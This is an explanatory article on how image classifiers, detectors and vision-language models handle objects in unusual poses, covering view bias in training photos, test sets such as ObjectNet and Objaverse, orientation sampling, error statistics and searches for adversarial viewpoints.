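# How vision models cope with objects in unusual poses and views

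## What counts as an unusual physical transformation?

Computer vision models identify what is in an image. Almost any of them can correctly name a school bus standing on a road, but the answer may change if the bus is lying on its side, even though people have little trouble recognizing it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that a well-known model of the time failed on buses that had flipped over or stood too close to the camera. Such scenes are rare, but they do occur. For example, two of Waymo's driverless cars hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it.

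### From an image to an answer

The simplest kind of model is a classifier, which scores an image for each label on a fixed list and outputs the label with the highest score. Many classifiers use the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The list has no "none of these" option, so an image that resembles nothing in the training data still gets one of the labels. A *pure vision network* is a classifier of this kind and produces no text.

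A detector has to find an object as well as classify it. According to the survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), it usually outputs a box around each object and a category label such as "car" or "chair". It can therefore make errors that a classifier cannot, such as missing the overturned bus or drawing a box around only half of it.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the two dominant designs for these models. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, so the same filter responds to a wheel wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches are relevant to which others, with much less built-in knowledge of space.

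A *vision-language model* learns from images and text together, and either matches images to text or answers questions about them. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the typical system into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder often splits the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, so an image 224 pixels square becomes 196 vectors. The language model takes in these vectors and the words of the question, then writes its answer one word or word-piece at a time. Free text is harder to mark than a label, because an answer such as "a yellow vehicle on its side" can be true of the bus without naming it.

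### The photographer's choice of view

All of these models learn from photographs, and people take photographs of objects from only a few directions. The *canonical view* of an object is the one from which people usually photograph it and most easily name it. Psychologists have known for decades that people agree on such views. When Palmer, Rosch and Chase asked people to rate pictures of a horse, they rated a side view from slightly off the axis highest and a view from above lowest.

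Mezuman and Weiss, in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, checked whether the views people prefer are also the most common on the web. They took the twelve categories from that experiment, downloaded 100 or 400 Google results for each and sorted them by view. In eleven categories, the most common view was the one people had rated best, or its mirror image. For horses, the most common view had the second-best rating. ImageNet's makers also gathered their pictures through search engines. The people who cleaned up the results checked that the object was present but had no instructions about its view, so the process would not have removed the bias.

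ImageNet may hold a thousand pictures of a thousand giraffes, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) put it in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, but most come from a few conventional angles because adults took them with handheld cameras. In *Every9D-22M*, Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026) plotted the camera directions in ImageNet3D and Pascal3D+, two collections of photographs with known object orientations. Most of the photographs were taken from roughly level with the object, and few from above or below. Objects' position and size in the frame are biased too. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that almost every ImageNet picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face.

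An image is *out-of-distribution* for a model if it is unlike the model's training data. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a semantic shift, where the test contains categories absent from training, from a covariate shift, where the categories are familiar but the images differ. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes while the probability of a label given an image, P(y|x), stays the same. The overturned bus is an example of covariate shift.

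Lin and colleagues stress that most leading vision-language models have closed training data, so nobody outside the companies that built them can check how many overturned buses the data contains. If a view is unusual in the photographs people take, that is evidence that it is out-of-distribution for a particular model's training set, but the evidence gets weaker as training sets grow.

### Six numbers and their effect on the image

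The *pose* of an object is its position and orientation relative to the camera: three numbers for position and three for rotation. *Lost in Space?* (2026) uses the common names. Pitch, yaw and roll are turns about the x, y and z axes, and the other three numbers are movements along those axes. Alcorn and colleagues apply them to a computer model of an object by moving every point v on its surface to

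$$v' = R_y R_p R_r v + T$$

where the three R's are the rotations for yaw, pitch and roll, and T is the shift in position. The order matters, because two quarter turns about different axes end in a different orientation if one swaps them.

The effect of a rotation on the image depends on where the camera is. An *in-plane rotation* is a turn about the line of sight, which leaves the same surfaces visible, as when someone turns a photograph on a table. An *out-of-plane rotation*, or rotation in depth, brings other surfaces of the object into view and hides some. If the bus tips over, its front makes a quarter turn in the image plane when viewed from straight ahead. Viewed from the kerb, the same fall is an out-of-plane rotation, because the row of windows turns out of view and the roof or the underside replaces it.

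Out-of-plane rotation can also make an object look shorter. If a distant camera faces the side of an 11-metre bus and the bus turns through an angle θ, that side spans only 11 cos θ metres of the view. This is half its length at 60 degrees, about a sixth at 80 and zero at 90. A view in which the object's long axis points towards the camera, hiding its length, is called a *foreshortened view*. Some turns don't change the view at all. Sommer and colleagues give a plain bottle no front because it looks the same however far it turns about its upright axis. Turning a mug the same way can hide or reveal its handle.

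The six kinds of change that matter most differ in what they move, hide and reveal:

| Change | What moves in the image | What disappears | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane rotation | The whole outline, about one point | Nothing | Nothing |
| Out-of-plane rotation | Parts shift, and lengths shrink or grow | Surfaces that faced the camera | Surfaces that faced away |
| Change of distance | Everything shrinks or grows | Fine detail when far, the edges of the object when very near | Fine detail when nearer |
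| Change of lighting | Only shadows and highlights | Detail in deep shadow or glare | Detail that shadow had covered |
| Occlusion | Nothing | Whatever lies behind the obstacle | Nothing of the object |
| Deformation | Parts, relative to one another | Whatever the moved parts cover | Whatever they uncover |

Of the rows, only the first three change the object's pose. A plain sideways shift also changes it. Lighting and occlusion come from the surroundings, and deformation changes an object's shape but not what it is, as when a chair folds or an otter shifts its posture. Real events combine these changes. A bus that tips over also casts a different shadow and may end up half behind a wall. A hand that turns a toy covers part of it, which is why the objects in Wang and colleagues' handheld videos are always partly hidden.

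Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, distinguish rotating an object in the image plane against an upright background from rotating the whole image. The object's outline turns the same way in both cases, but the object clashes with its background only in the first.

### Noise, patches and searched-for views

Many robustness tests change an image's pixels but not the scene it shows. Abbas and Deny point out that most of these distortions affect the texture of objects and preserve the image's overall structure, whereas a change of pose rearranges that structure. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker crafts to make a particular model fail. Some contain a faint pattern of pixel changes that no camera would record. A printed patch is harder to classify because someone can stick it on a real bus and photograph the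 result. But the patch is added to the scene only to deceive the model.

A change counts as a physical transformation if it could happen by accident and the object stays what it was. An overturned bus qualifies because a bus can tip over without an attacker and is still a bus afterward.

An *adversarial viewpoint* is a physically possible view found by searching for one that makes a given model fail. In their work on tiny shifts, Azulay and Weiss distinguish this kind of search from their own method, which applies one fixed change to every image and counts the failures. This count estimates how often a model fails under that change, whereas a successful search proves that a failure exists without showing how often it would occur with an ordinary camera.

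### Measuring the damage

The *accuracy drop* is a model's accuracy on the upright control minus its accuracy on the unusual view, in percentage points. The *upright control* is the same object in its usual view, with the rendering or photography otherwise unchanged. Abbas and Deny, for instance, count an object as upright if it is within 10 degrees of its usual pose. If a model correctly names 98 of 100 objects when they are upright and 68 of the same 100 when they are turned, the accuracy drop is 30 percentage points.

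Accuracy on the turned images alone would be misleading. A second model might get 70 images right when they are upright and 68 when they are turned. The two models would look equally good on the turned images, even though turning lowered the second model's score by only 2 points. Most of the second model's errors would have another cause, perhaps artificial-looking graphics or labels that it never learned well.

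The drop also has weaknesses. It is a net figure, so it doesn't show exactly how many objects went from right to wrong. In the first example the number was between 30 and 32, because the model may have recognized up to two objects when turned that it got wrong upright. The drop can also make weak models look robust, since a model that gets only 5 of 100 upright objects right cannot lose more than 5 points. A fair comparison therefore gives the upright accuracy next to the drop.

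### How much invariance to ask for

*Invariance* means giving the same answer, such as the object's name, when the pose changes. *Equivariance* means that the model's internal representation changes in a predictable way when the pose changes, so one can read the pose from it. A model can have both, as a simple case from Azulay and Weiss shows. In a pure convolution, shifting the image shifts a feature detector's responses by the same amount, which is equivariance. The sum of those responses over all positions stays the same, which is invariance. Real networks usually skip some positions to save computation, which breaks the guarantee even for shifts. Ordinary convolution offers no such guarantee for rotations.

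Azulay and Weiss also distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns like those in the training data. By analogy, a model might recognize overturned cars because its training data included many, but still fail to recognize an overturned bus.

Wang and colleagues examined the last hidden layer of a classifier while a mug made two full turns in front of the camera. Some of the layer's 2,048 units stayed active throughout, while the activity of others rose and fell with the appearance of the handle. If the answer "mug" depended mainly on the second group, it would rest on a *brittle feature*, an image property that a model's answer depends on but that can disappear even though the object stays the same. The handle is good evidence that an object is a mug, but it is brittle because half a turn can hide it.

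A *diagnostic case* is a test that people pass and a model fails, in a way that shows which feature the model relied on. The best network that Abbas and Deny tested labelled a bicycle as a unicycle in many poses. This hints that the network relied on two wheels being clearly separate in the image, but confirming this would require varying the wheels and the pose separately.

It matters that people pass the test, because some views don't show enough to identify the object. A jeep photographed from below could be almost any car, and a hammerhead shark with its hammer out of sight looks like an ordinary shark. Abbas and Deny expect people to make these mistakes too, so they are not evidence of a defect in the model.

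For other things, orientation is part of the meaning. An arrow that points left gives a different instruction from one that points right. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) notes that a model ought to ignore some slant in handwriting, but that one that ignored every rotation might be unable to tell a 6 from a 9. The rotation-invariant method in *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) grouped handwritten sixes and nines poorly, and its accuracy rose significantly when the nines were removed. Some eye charts test only which way a letter E faces, which a fully rotation-invariant model could not detect. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports that commercial models did well when the E faced right and that their errors were concentrated on one direction.

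Vision models can do worse on rotated images even when ambiguous symbols are removed. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) describes a test on photographed house numbers, in which sixes and nines are indistinguishable under rotation. With both digits removed, a conventional network's error still rose from 2.09% on the original images to 5.39% on the rotated ones.

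## How is a test set of unusual views built?

Unusual views, such as that of an overturned bus, are too rare to collect enough photographs of them by chance, so researchers have to create them. They can render a 3D model, ask people to pose and photograph a real object, film an object from all sides, or rotate an existing photograph. These methods differ in which of the six pose numbers researchers can control and in what else changes with the pose.

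### Rendered 3D models

Rendering gives the most control. A researcher can set all six numbers exactly and turn the bus without changing its paint, the road or the sunlight. 3DB, a tool from researchers at MIT and Microsoft, automates this with the graphics program Blender. The user supplies objects and scenes and chooses what to vary, such as pose, lighting or background. The software then renders the images, runs a vision model on them and logs its predictions. Meta's PUG image sets, rendered with the Unreal game engine, show objects in realistic scenes and vary the same kinds of factors separately.

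The drawbacks are that the images are not photographs and that somebody must first model the object. Finding 3D models is much less of a problem than it was. *Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022) gathered more than 800,000 of them from Sketchfab, a website where artists share their work. Crowdworkers confirmed that about 47,000 of the objects each belonged to one of 1,156 categories.

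The team rendered each of these 47,000 objects in 12 random orientations, on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. They tested seven versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that picks the caption closest to an image, and measured both the share of single images each version labelled correctly and the share of objects it labelled correctly in at least one of the 12 images. The version with the best single-image score labelled 32.9% of images correctly and 52.1% of objects correctly at least once. Across the seven versions, the two scores differed by 18 to 23 percentage points.

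Deitke and colleagues estimate accuracy on a canonical view by the share of objects a model recognizes in at least one of 12 views. This score is a poor substitute for an upright control. If the orientations are uniform, the chance that any of the 12 falls within 30 degrees of a given orientation is only about 9%. Extra attempts also raise the score by luck. A model with an independent 10% chance of recognizing an object in each view would succeed at least once on 72% of objects.

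The figures also don't show how much of the error is due to pose. The model with the best single-view score failed on all 12 views of 48% of the objects. On the other 52%, it was right on about 63% of views, so many of its errors seem to depend more on the object than on the angle. An upright render of every object would help separate the two.

### ObjectNet: photographs taken to instruction

To build *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. They began with 420 common household objects and dropped those that were too rare or that workers could not easily or safely move. This left 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

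The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each chose an object they owned from a list of ten. The list described each object in a few words and, except for forks and spoons, showed no pictures, because a picture might have steered people towards one kind of teapot, for example. The worker's phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the usual pose to the requested one, and the box stayed on the camera screen as a guide while the worker held or propped up the object. The software drew each request at random from 50 rotations, three camera positions (above, at 45 degrees and from the side) and four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom). Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

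5,982 workers submitted 95,824 images, and the team kept 50,000. Almost a quarter of the submissions were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object. Reviewers rejected only clear violations, to avoid biasing the set towards easy pictures.

The photographs have real lighting, clutter and wear, which renders often lack, but the poses are only approximate. The instructions allow 600 combinations of rotation, camera position and room, but an average category has only about 160 images, so most combinations are missing. Pose also still varies with category, because some objects are hard to balance in odd positions. The method can't cover unusual poses of objects too large to tip over at home, such as buses.

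Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). On the 113 shared categories, the classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of those categories. ImageNet's photographs show different objects in different surroundings, so they are not an upright control, and the gap is not an accuracy drop in the sense used here.

### The dispute over the 40 to 45 points

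To find out what caused the fall, Barbu and colleagues broke down the results of one classifier, ResNet-152. The gap between the best and worst settings was 20 points for rotation and 15 each for camera position and room. They concluded that these three factors explain much of the fall.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team ranked the settings separately within each category before averaging. In each category, some setting comes out best, even if only by luck. A shared category has about 164 images, or 41 per room. If the classifier's true accuracy were 29% in every room, which is its overall score on the shared categories, chance would produce an average gap of about 15 points between the best room and the worst. For the three camera positions, the gap would be about 10 points. With 50 rotations, a category has only about three images of each, so ranking them is even noisier.

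Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, raised another objection. ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room, and a classifier may name something else in it. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the shared categories and gave the classifiers only what was inside. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures, and 20 to 30 points higher than when he ran the same code on the whole images. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Overall accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet.

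Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn in *ImageNet-Hard* that a model could improve on ObjectNet by learning to zoom in on the centre of the picture, without getting any better at unusual poses. They cut 324 crops from every picture, at 36 scales and nine positions. For each position, they counted how many pictures a ResNet-50 got right in at least one crop. On ObjectNet, the worst position scored about 23 points below the centre, compared with 1 to 5 points on most of the other image sets.

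Clutter and framing therefore account for a substantial part of the original 40 to 45 points. These experiments don't show how much of the rest is due to pose, because no one photographed the same objects upright in the same settings.

The drop in accuracy on ObjectNet has since largely disappeared for the best models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta model that scored 88.2% on the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, above its 85.4% on ImageNet. The ObjectNet score covers only 113 categories, though, while ImageNet has 1,000. The model scored 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet categories. In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people named the objects in each scene correctly about 95% of the time.

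Smaller models do much worse, and training that raises scores on ordinary photographs can lower them on ObjectNet. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), a small CLIP model initially scored 64.4% on ImageNet and 54.7% on ObjectNet. Further training on web images and captions raised the ImageNet score to between 65.3% and 66.6% but lowered the ObjectNet score to about 51%.

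To test detectors, Borji (2022) drew a box around one object in each of 5,875 ObjectNet images (*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*). The detectors had trained on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, and were scored by average precision, which measures how well they find, box and label objects. EfficientDet scored 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on the ObjectNet images. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. If several chairs stood together, Borji tried to put them all in one box, so a detector that correctly boxed each chair could lose credit.

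### Objects filmed from all sides

Filming a real object gives many views of it, including an upright one. The oldest method is to use a turntable. COIL-100 (1996) has 72 views of each of 100 objects, and NORB (2004) added changes in camera height and lighting. iLab-20M (2016) is far larger, with almost 22 million images that also vary in background and focus. But an object on a turntable stands on its base, so the images never show its underside.

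Wang and colleagues made Toybox partly to fill this gap. A person wearing glasses with a built-in camera held each object and turned it about one axis at a time, making two full turns in 20 seconds, or about 1.2 degrees per frame at 30 frames a second. The speed was roughly constant, so the time in the clip gives the approximate pose. The team also defined a canonical view for each category, such as a mug standing upright with its handle to the right. The drawbacks are that a hand appears in every picture, the background is always the same off-white wall, and toys or scale models replace real animals and vehicles.

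CO3D has much more variety. It consists of 18,669 videos filmed by crowdworkers, and software has estimated the camera's position for 1.5 million frames (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2022, *PeRFception*). The workers moved the camera around each object without moving the object itself, so the videos show backs and sides well, but few undersides and hardly any objects that have fallen over.

| Collection | What moves | Categories | Objects | Views of each object |
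|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | Turntable | 100 | 100 | 72 |
| NORB | Turntable | 5 | 50 | 648 |
| iLab-20M | Turntable | 15 | 25 to 160 per category | 88 |
| Toybox | Hand | 12 | 360 | About 4,200 |
| CO3D | Camera | About 50 | About 19,000 | About 80 frames |

Software can also fill in views that the camera missed. Jeong and colleagues fitted a 3D grid of colours and densities to each CO3D video, from which they could render the object from new positions. The renders matched frames left out of the fitting well. But those frames came from the same walk around the object, so the match is only weak evidence that a view from underneath would be accurate.

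### Ordinary photographs, rotated

Rotating a photograph digitally is easy and works for any object, even one as large as a bus. The original photograph serves as the upright control. However, this method produces only in-plane rotations, and it turns the background along with the object.

Rotating a square photograph by 45 degrees leaves the corners of its frame blank, and a model might react to them. Cropping to the largest upright square that stays filled removes the blank corners, but leaves an image with sides 71% as long as the original's and half its area. A fair test crops the upright control in the same way. Quarter turns of a square image leave no blank corners.

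### Drawing orientations without a bias

Drawing yaw, pitch and roll uniformly in a renderer does not produce uniformly distributed orientations. Suppose roll turns the bus about its long axis, pitch then tilts that axis up or down, and yaw finally turns the bus about the vertical. The poles of pitch, the middle angle, are the two positions in which the bus stands on its nose or tail. If pitch is uniform between −90 and 90 degrees, it falls within 10 degrees of a pole in 20/180, or 11%, of draws.

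Under a uniform distribution, the long axis would be equally likely to point at any part of a sphere around the bus. The two caps within 10 degrees of the poles cover 1 − cos 10°, or 1.5%, of the sphere, so the naive method produces about seven times too many buses standing on end. If a model scored 30% on those views and 70% on all others, its average would be 65.6% with the naive method and 69.4% with a uniform one.

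A correct method uses unit quaternions. A unit quaternion is a set of four numbers whose squares add up to 1, and it describes a single turn about some axis. For a turn through an angle θ about an axis with direction (a, b, c), it is

$$q = \left(\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2},\; a\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2},\; b\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2},\; c\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

where a² + b² + c² = 1. To draw one at random, take four independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide each by the square root of the sum of their squares:

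$$q = \frac{(g_1, g_2, g_3, g_4)}{\sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + g_3^2 + g_4^2}}$$

This works because the joint distribution of four such numbers is the same in every direction in four-dimensional space. Every orientation corresponds to two opposite quaternions, q and −q, so the double counting doesn't make any orientation more likely than another. Another method is to draw yaw and roll uniformly over a full circle and set pitch to the arcsine of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

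The right distribution of orientations depends on what the test is for. To predict failures on the road, a test set should weight orientations by how often they occur. A bus that has tipped over, for example, usually comes to rest on its side or roof, and almost never on its nose. Uniform sampling is suited to finding out how a model does across all orientations without deciding in advance which ones matter.

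### Six checks before counting errors

Even a well-sampled set can mislead. These checks follow roughly the order in which a researcher would need them.

1. Make an upright control for every object. A random sample won't supply one, since only about 1 in 3,500 uniform orientations lies within 10 degrees of any given orientation. Decide also what to do about size. A bus that turns end-on takes up less of the picture, and moving the camera closer to compensate adds a second change.

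2. Remove objects that look the same after the turn. Barbu and colleagues labelled two axes on most objects, one on objects with rotational symmetry and none on balls. If a fifth of the objects in a test don't visibly change, a true drop of 30 points on the others shows up as 24. Objects with no usual way up, such as a safety pin, should go too, because they have no upright control.

3. Show the unusual views to people who have not seen the upright ones, and drop any view that most of them cannot name. In ObjectNet, the images that people consistently got wrong mostly showed untypical specimens or views that hid too much. A later comparison between people and models then needs a fresh group of people and views that nobody filtered in this way. Otherwise the filter guarantees the people a high score.

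4. Choose the background deliberately. A plain one removes misleading context, but may itself be unlike the training photographs. An upright street behind an overturned bus tests pose and context together. Models differ here as well: Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre helped the ImageNet-trained classifiers but not CLIP, which seems to need some background. The control should have the same background as the unusual view.

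5. Fix the answer format before running any model. A shorter list of labels makes the task easier, as Perception Encoder's two ObjectNet scores suggest. Some tests count an answer as correct if the right label is among a model's top five, which is more forgiving when a picture contains several objects. Free-text answers need marking rules, also written in advance.

6. Don't select images because one model failed on them. The makers of ImageNet-A kept photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. In the tests by Taesiri and colleagues, a ResNet-50 got 0.2% of them right and the much older AlexNet got 1.8%, although AlexNet is about 20 points worse on ImageNet. The selection had reversed the ranking. Views from a search for one model's failures have the same problem when they serve to compare models.

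### Why 1,000 images may count as 150

A set with 50 objects and 20 views of each has 1,000 images. If a model gets 70% of them right, the usual formula gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} = 0.0145$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The formula assumes that the images are independent, but 20 views of the same bus are not. If the model handles this bus well from one angle, it will probably handle it well from others. The correlation within an object, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one view tells nothing about the others, and 1 if all views of an object succeed or fail together. With m views per object, the standard error grows by a factor of

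$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 20 views and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is the square root of 6.7, or about 2.6. The standard error becomes 3.8 points, the same as for a set of about 150 independent images. The 95% confidence interval widens from roughly 67–73% to 63–77%, which is too wide to distinguish many of the models researchers want to compare.

The Objaverse figures show that assuming a correlation of 0.3 is not pessimistic. One model got 32.9% of all views right, but it got at least one of the 12 views right for only 52.1% of the objects. Its answers on different views of the same object must therefore be strongly correlated, with a correlation of at least 0.4.

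Adding more views of the same objects barely reduces the standard error. With a correlation of 0.3, it is still 3.5 points for an unlimited number of views of 50 objects. Spreading the 1,000 images over 200 objects, with five views each, lowers it to about 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in training. With 1,100 training images per category, a classifier's error rate on ImageNet photographs was 61% when each category's images showed one toy and 21% when they showed 30 different toys.

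The standard error of the accuracy drop needs its own calculation because each object appears both upright and turned. The simplest way is to compute the drop for each object separately and divide the standard deviation of those 50 drops by the square root of 50. An object that is hard for the model in every pose has a drop near zero, so its general difficulty cancels out. For more complicated designs, a researcher can recompute the result many times on random resamples of the set. Each resample has to draw whole objects with all their views, because drawing single images would wrongly treat views of the same object as independent.

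### Renders against photographs

An upright control corrects for differences between renders and photographs that are the same in every pose, but not for a render that is worse from some sides than from others. Artists often put little detail into the underside of a 3D model because they don't expect anyone to look at it. A rendered bus without axles or an exhaust pipe is harder to recognise from below than a real one, and testers would wrongly attribute the extra difficulty to the pose. Renders can also understate the effect of pose, because they lack the blur and clutter that make an odd view harder to recognise in a real photograph. A sensible precaution is to photograph some of the same objects in the same poses and check whether accuracy drops by a similar amount.

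### Test images in the training data

A test measures little if the model has already trained on its images. To guard against this, Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet under a licence that forbids adjusting a model on its images. They also added a red border one pixel wide to every image to help people find copies in training sets. Users must remove the border just before testing. Neither measure helps much when a model's training data isn't public.

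The ObjectNet team also ran an experiment that gives an idea of how leakage might affect accuracy. In a one-time exception to their rule, they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures and tested it on the shared categories. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% after training on eight pictures per category, and to 50% with 64. Training all the layers on leaked images could raise it further.

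When test images leak into the training data, the effect on a test of pose depends on which ones leak. If the training set contains the upright pictures but not the turned ones, the model scores higher on upright objects, and its drop in accuracy on turned ones looks too large. If the training set contains both, the drop may look too small. Researchers can render objects in new orientations for every test, although the 3D models and their thumbnails may still be in the training data. Photographs take longer to replace. Barbu and colleagues automated most of the collection of photographs for ObjectNet, partly so that they could discard the dataset and gather a new version at regular intervals.

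## How are the views that fool a model found?

A search for adversarial viewpoints can find failures that random sampling might miss because they occur in only a few poses. The search renders an object, such as a bus, reads the model's scores, and changes the pose in a way that should raise the score for a wrong label. It repeats these steps until the model's predicted label changes or the search reaches a set limit on computation.

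### Climbing towards a wrong label

Alcorn and colleagues express the task as

$$w^* = \arg\max_w f_t(R(w;\phi))$$

where w is the list of pose numbers, φ is everything that stays fixed (the object's shape and paint, the background, the lights and the camera), R is the renderer, and f_t is the model's score for a chosen wrong label t, such as "snowplow". The solution w* is the pose with the highest score for that label. An untargeted search instead lowers the score for the correct label and accepts any error.

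Robot-control models output movements rather than labels, so *Eva-VLA* (2025) searches for physical changes that push the robot's movements as far as possible from its normal ones. This is a looser objective than causing a wrong label, because a different movement may still complete the task.

Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next pose. Random search draws new poses and keeps the best. The finite-difference method estimates the slope of the score for each pose number by rendering the bus with that number slightly higher and slightly lower. It then moves all the numbers in the direction that raises the score. The third method uses a differentiable renderer, which computes the slope directly by calculus. Standard renderers can't do this because a pixel's colour jumps when an object's edge crosses it.

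Each method started from the best of 300 random poses and took 100 steps. For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels the network had most often given it in earlier random poses.

| Method | Trials that reached the target label (median) | Score for the target label (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

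Finite differences worked best, but the comparison was uneven because each step took 18 renders, while a step of random search took one. The team wrote each angle as a cosine and a sine, so finite differences had to work with nine numbers in total. The differentiable renderer gave noisy slopes and needed different lighting settings, so its results are not directly comparable with the other two. Random search did as well as it did partly because a pose has so few numbers, and it would not work in an attack that changes thousands of pixels separately.

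### Thirty objects, three million poses each

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that their main network, Google's Inception-v3, recognized with high confidence. Twenty of the 30 were vehicles. To check the renders, they showed the network each object upright, from 12 sides and at three distances. It got 83.23% of these views right, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's photographs. Poor graphics therefore can't explain the later failures, at least at those distances.

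They then placed each object in a million random poses under each of three lighting settings. For the median object, the network was right only 3.09% of the time, and accuracy was low in all three settings. The network did much better on balls. Its error rate was 4 or 5% for three footballs and just under 50% for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball.

Another test began with poses that the network had got right and changed one pose number at a time, trying 100 new values for each. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8.02 degrees in pitch, 9.17 in roll and 10.31 in yaw. These were the smallest harmful turns among many tried, so a turn of 10 degrees did not necessarily cause an error. The starting poses were also random rather than canonical views, and some may already have been close to failing.

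The failures also occurred with real photographs. The team collected 150 web photographs that Inception-v3 misclassified and recreated them with their 3D models. Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renders based on photographs that looked unlike those in ImageNet.

### What the 97% includes

The well-known claim that networks misclassify 97% of an object's poses comes from the median of 3.09%. The random poses varied the object's distance and its place in the frame as well as its rotation, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rotation alone.

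The random poses covered a depth range of 28 units, whereas the check on upright objects used distances of 4, 6 and 8. At most about a seventh of the random poses can have fallen between 4 and 8. A bus 24 units away covers a ninth of the area it covers at 8. The correct answers were clustered among objects near the camera, so many of the errors may be due to the objects' small size in the image. Some objects were also partly outside the frame, because only their centres had to be inside it.

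Accuracy also varied widely between objects, from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella, and the mean was about 7%, more than twice the median. A moving van, a station wagon, a minivan and a minibus were among the lowest scorers. ImageNet has a separate label for each of these, so mistaking the minivan for a minibus counted as a failure. The team also sampled yaw, pitch and roll uniformly, which gives some orientations too much weight, and had no score for people on the same poses.

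Rotation still caused many of the failures. When the team changed one parameter of a correctly classified pose at random, the typical failure rate was 83% for pitch, 81% for roll, 69% for yaw and 81% for depth, compared with 42% for a sideways shift and 49% for a vertical one. They also varied the pitch and roll of 15 four-wheeled vehicles at one short distance, and they report that 83% of the sampled poses fooled the network for all 15. The 97% figure is not the failure rate for rotation, and the study doesn't give one for all 30 objects.

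### Do other models fail on the same poses?

Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet result is little evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects.

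The test on the detector YOLOv3 is more informative because it had a control. The team used 13 objects that the detector recognized well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 was correct on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got right, but it failed on 75.5% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong, including all but 4 of 1,350 images of the school bus. The two models clearly failed on many of the same images, though distance may explain some of the overlap.

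The team also tried to fix the problem by training AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 renders of each of the 30 objects in failing poses. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Each class had just one 3D model in training, so the network could learn, for example, the paint on one school bus instead of the shape that all school buses share. It may also have learned to recognise the renders by their plain grey background.

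### ViewFool: searching around a reconstructed object

A search through an artist's 3D model finds bad views of that model, which may differ from any real bus. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched around objects reconstructed from pictures instead. They used a *neural radiance field*, a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density τ. To render a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, divides the ray into short stretches of length δ, and adds up their colours:

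$$C = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\tau_i\delta_i}, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here α_i is the share of light that stretch i blocks, and T_i is the share that gets through everything in front of it. Training adjusts the network until its renders match the input pictures (100 per object). The network can then render views that are not among those pictures.

ViewFool looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints. It adjusts a probability distribution p over camera positions and angles to solve

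$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[L(f(R(v)),y)\right] + \lambda H(p)$$

The first term is the model's average loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label y a low score. The second is the entropy of p, which measures how spread out p is, multiplied by a weight λ. Without the second term, the best solution would be a single point. A region is more useful because nobody can put a real camera at exactly the right point, and because a flaw in the reconstruction is unlikely to fool the model from many directions at once.

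In each of 100 rounds, the search renders 50 views from the current distribution and shifts the distribution towards the views with the highest loss. It doesn't differentiate through the renderer, because that would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one image. The search and the reconstruction together took about 11 hours per object on one graphics processor.

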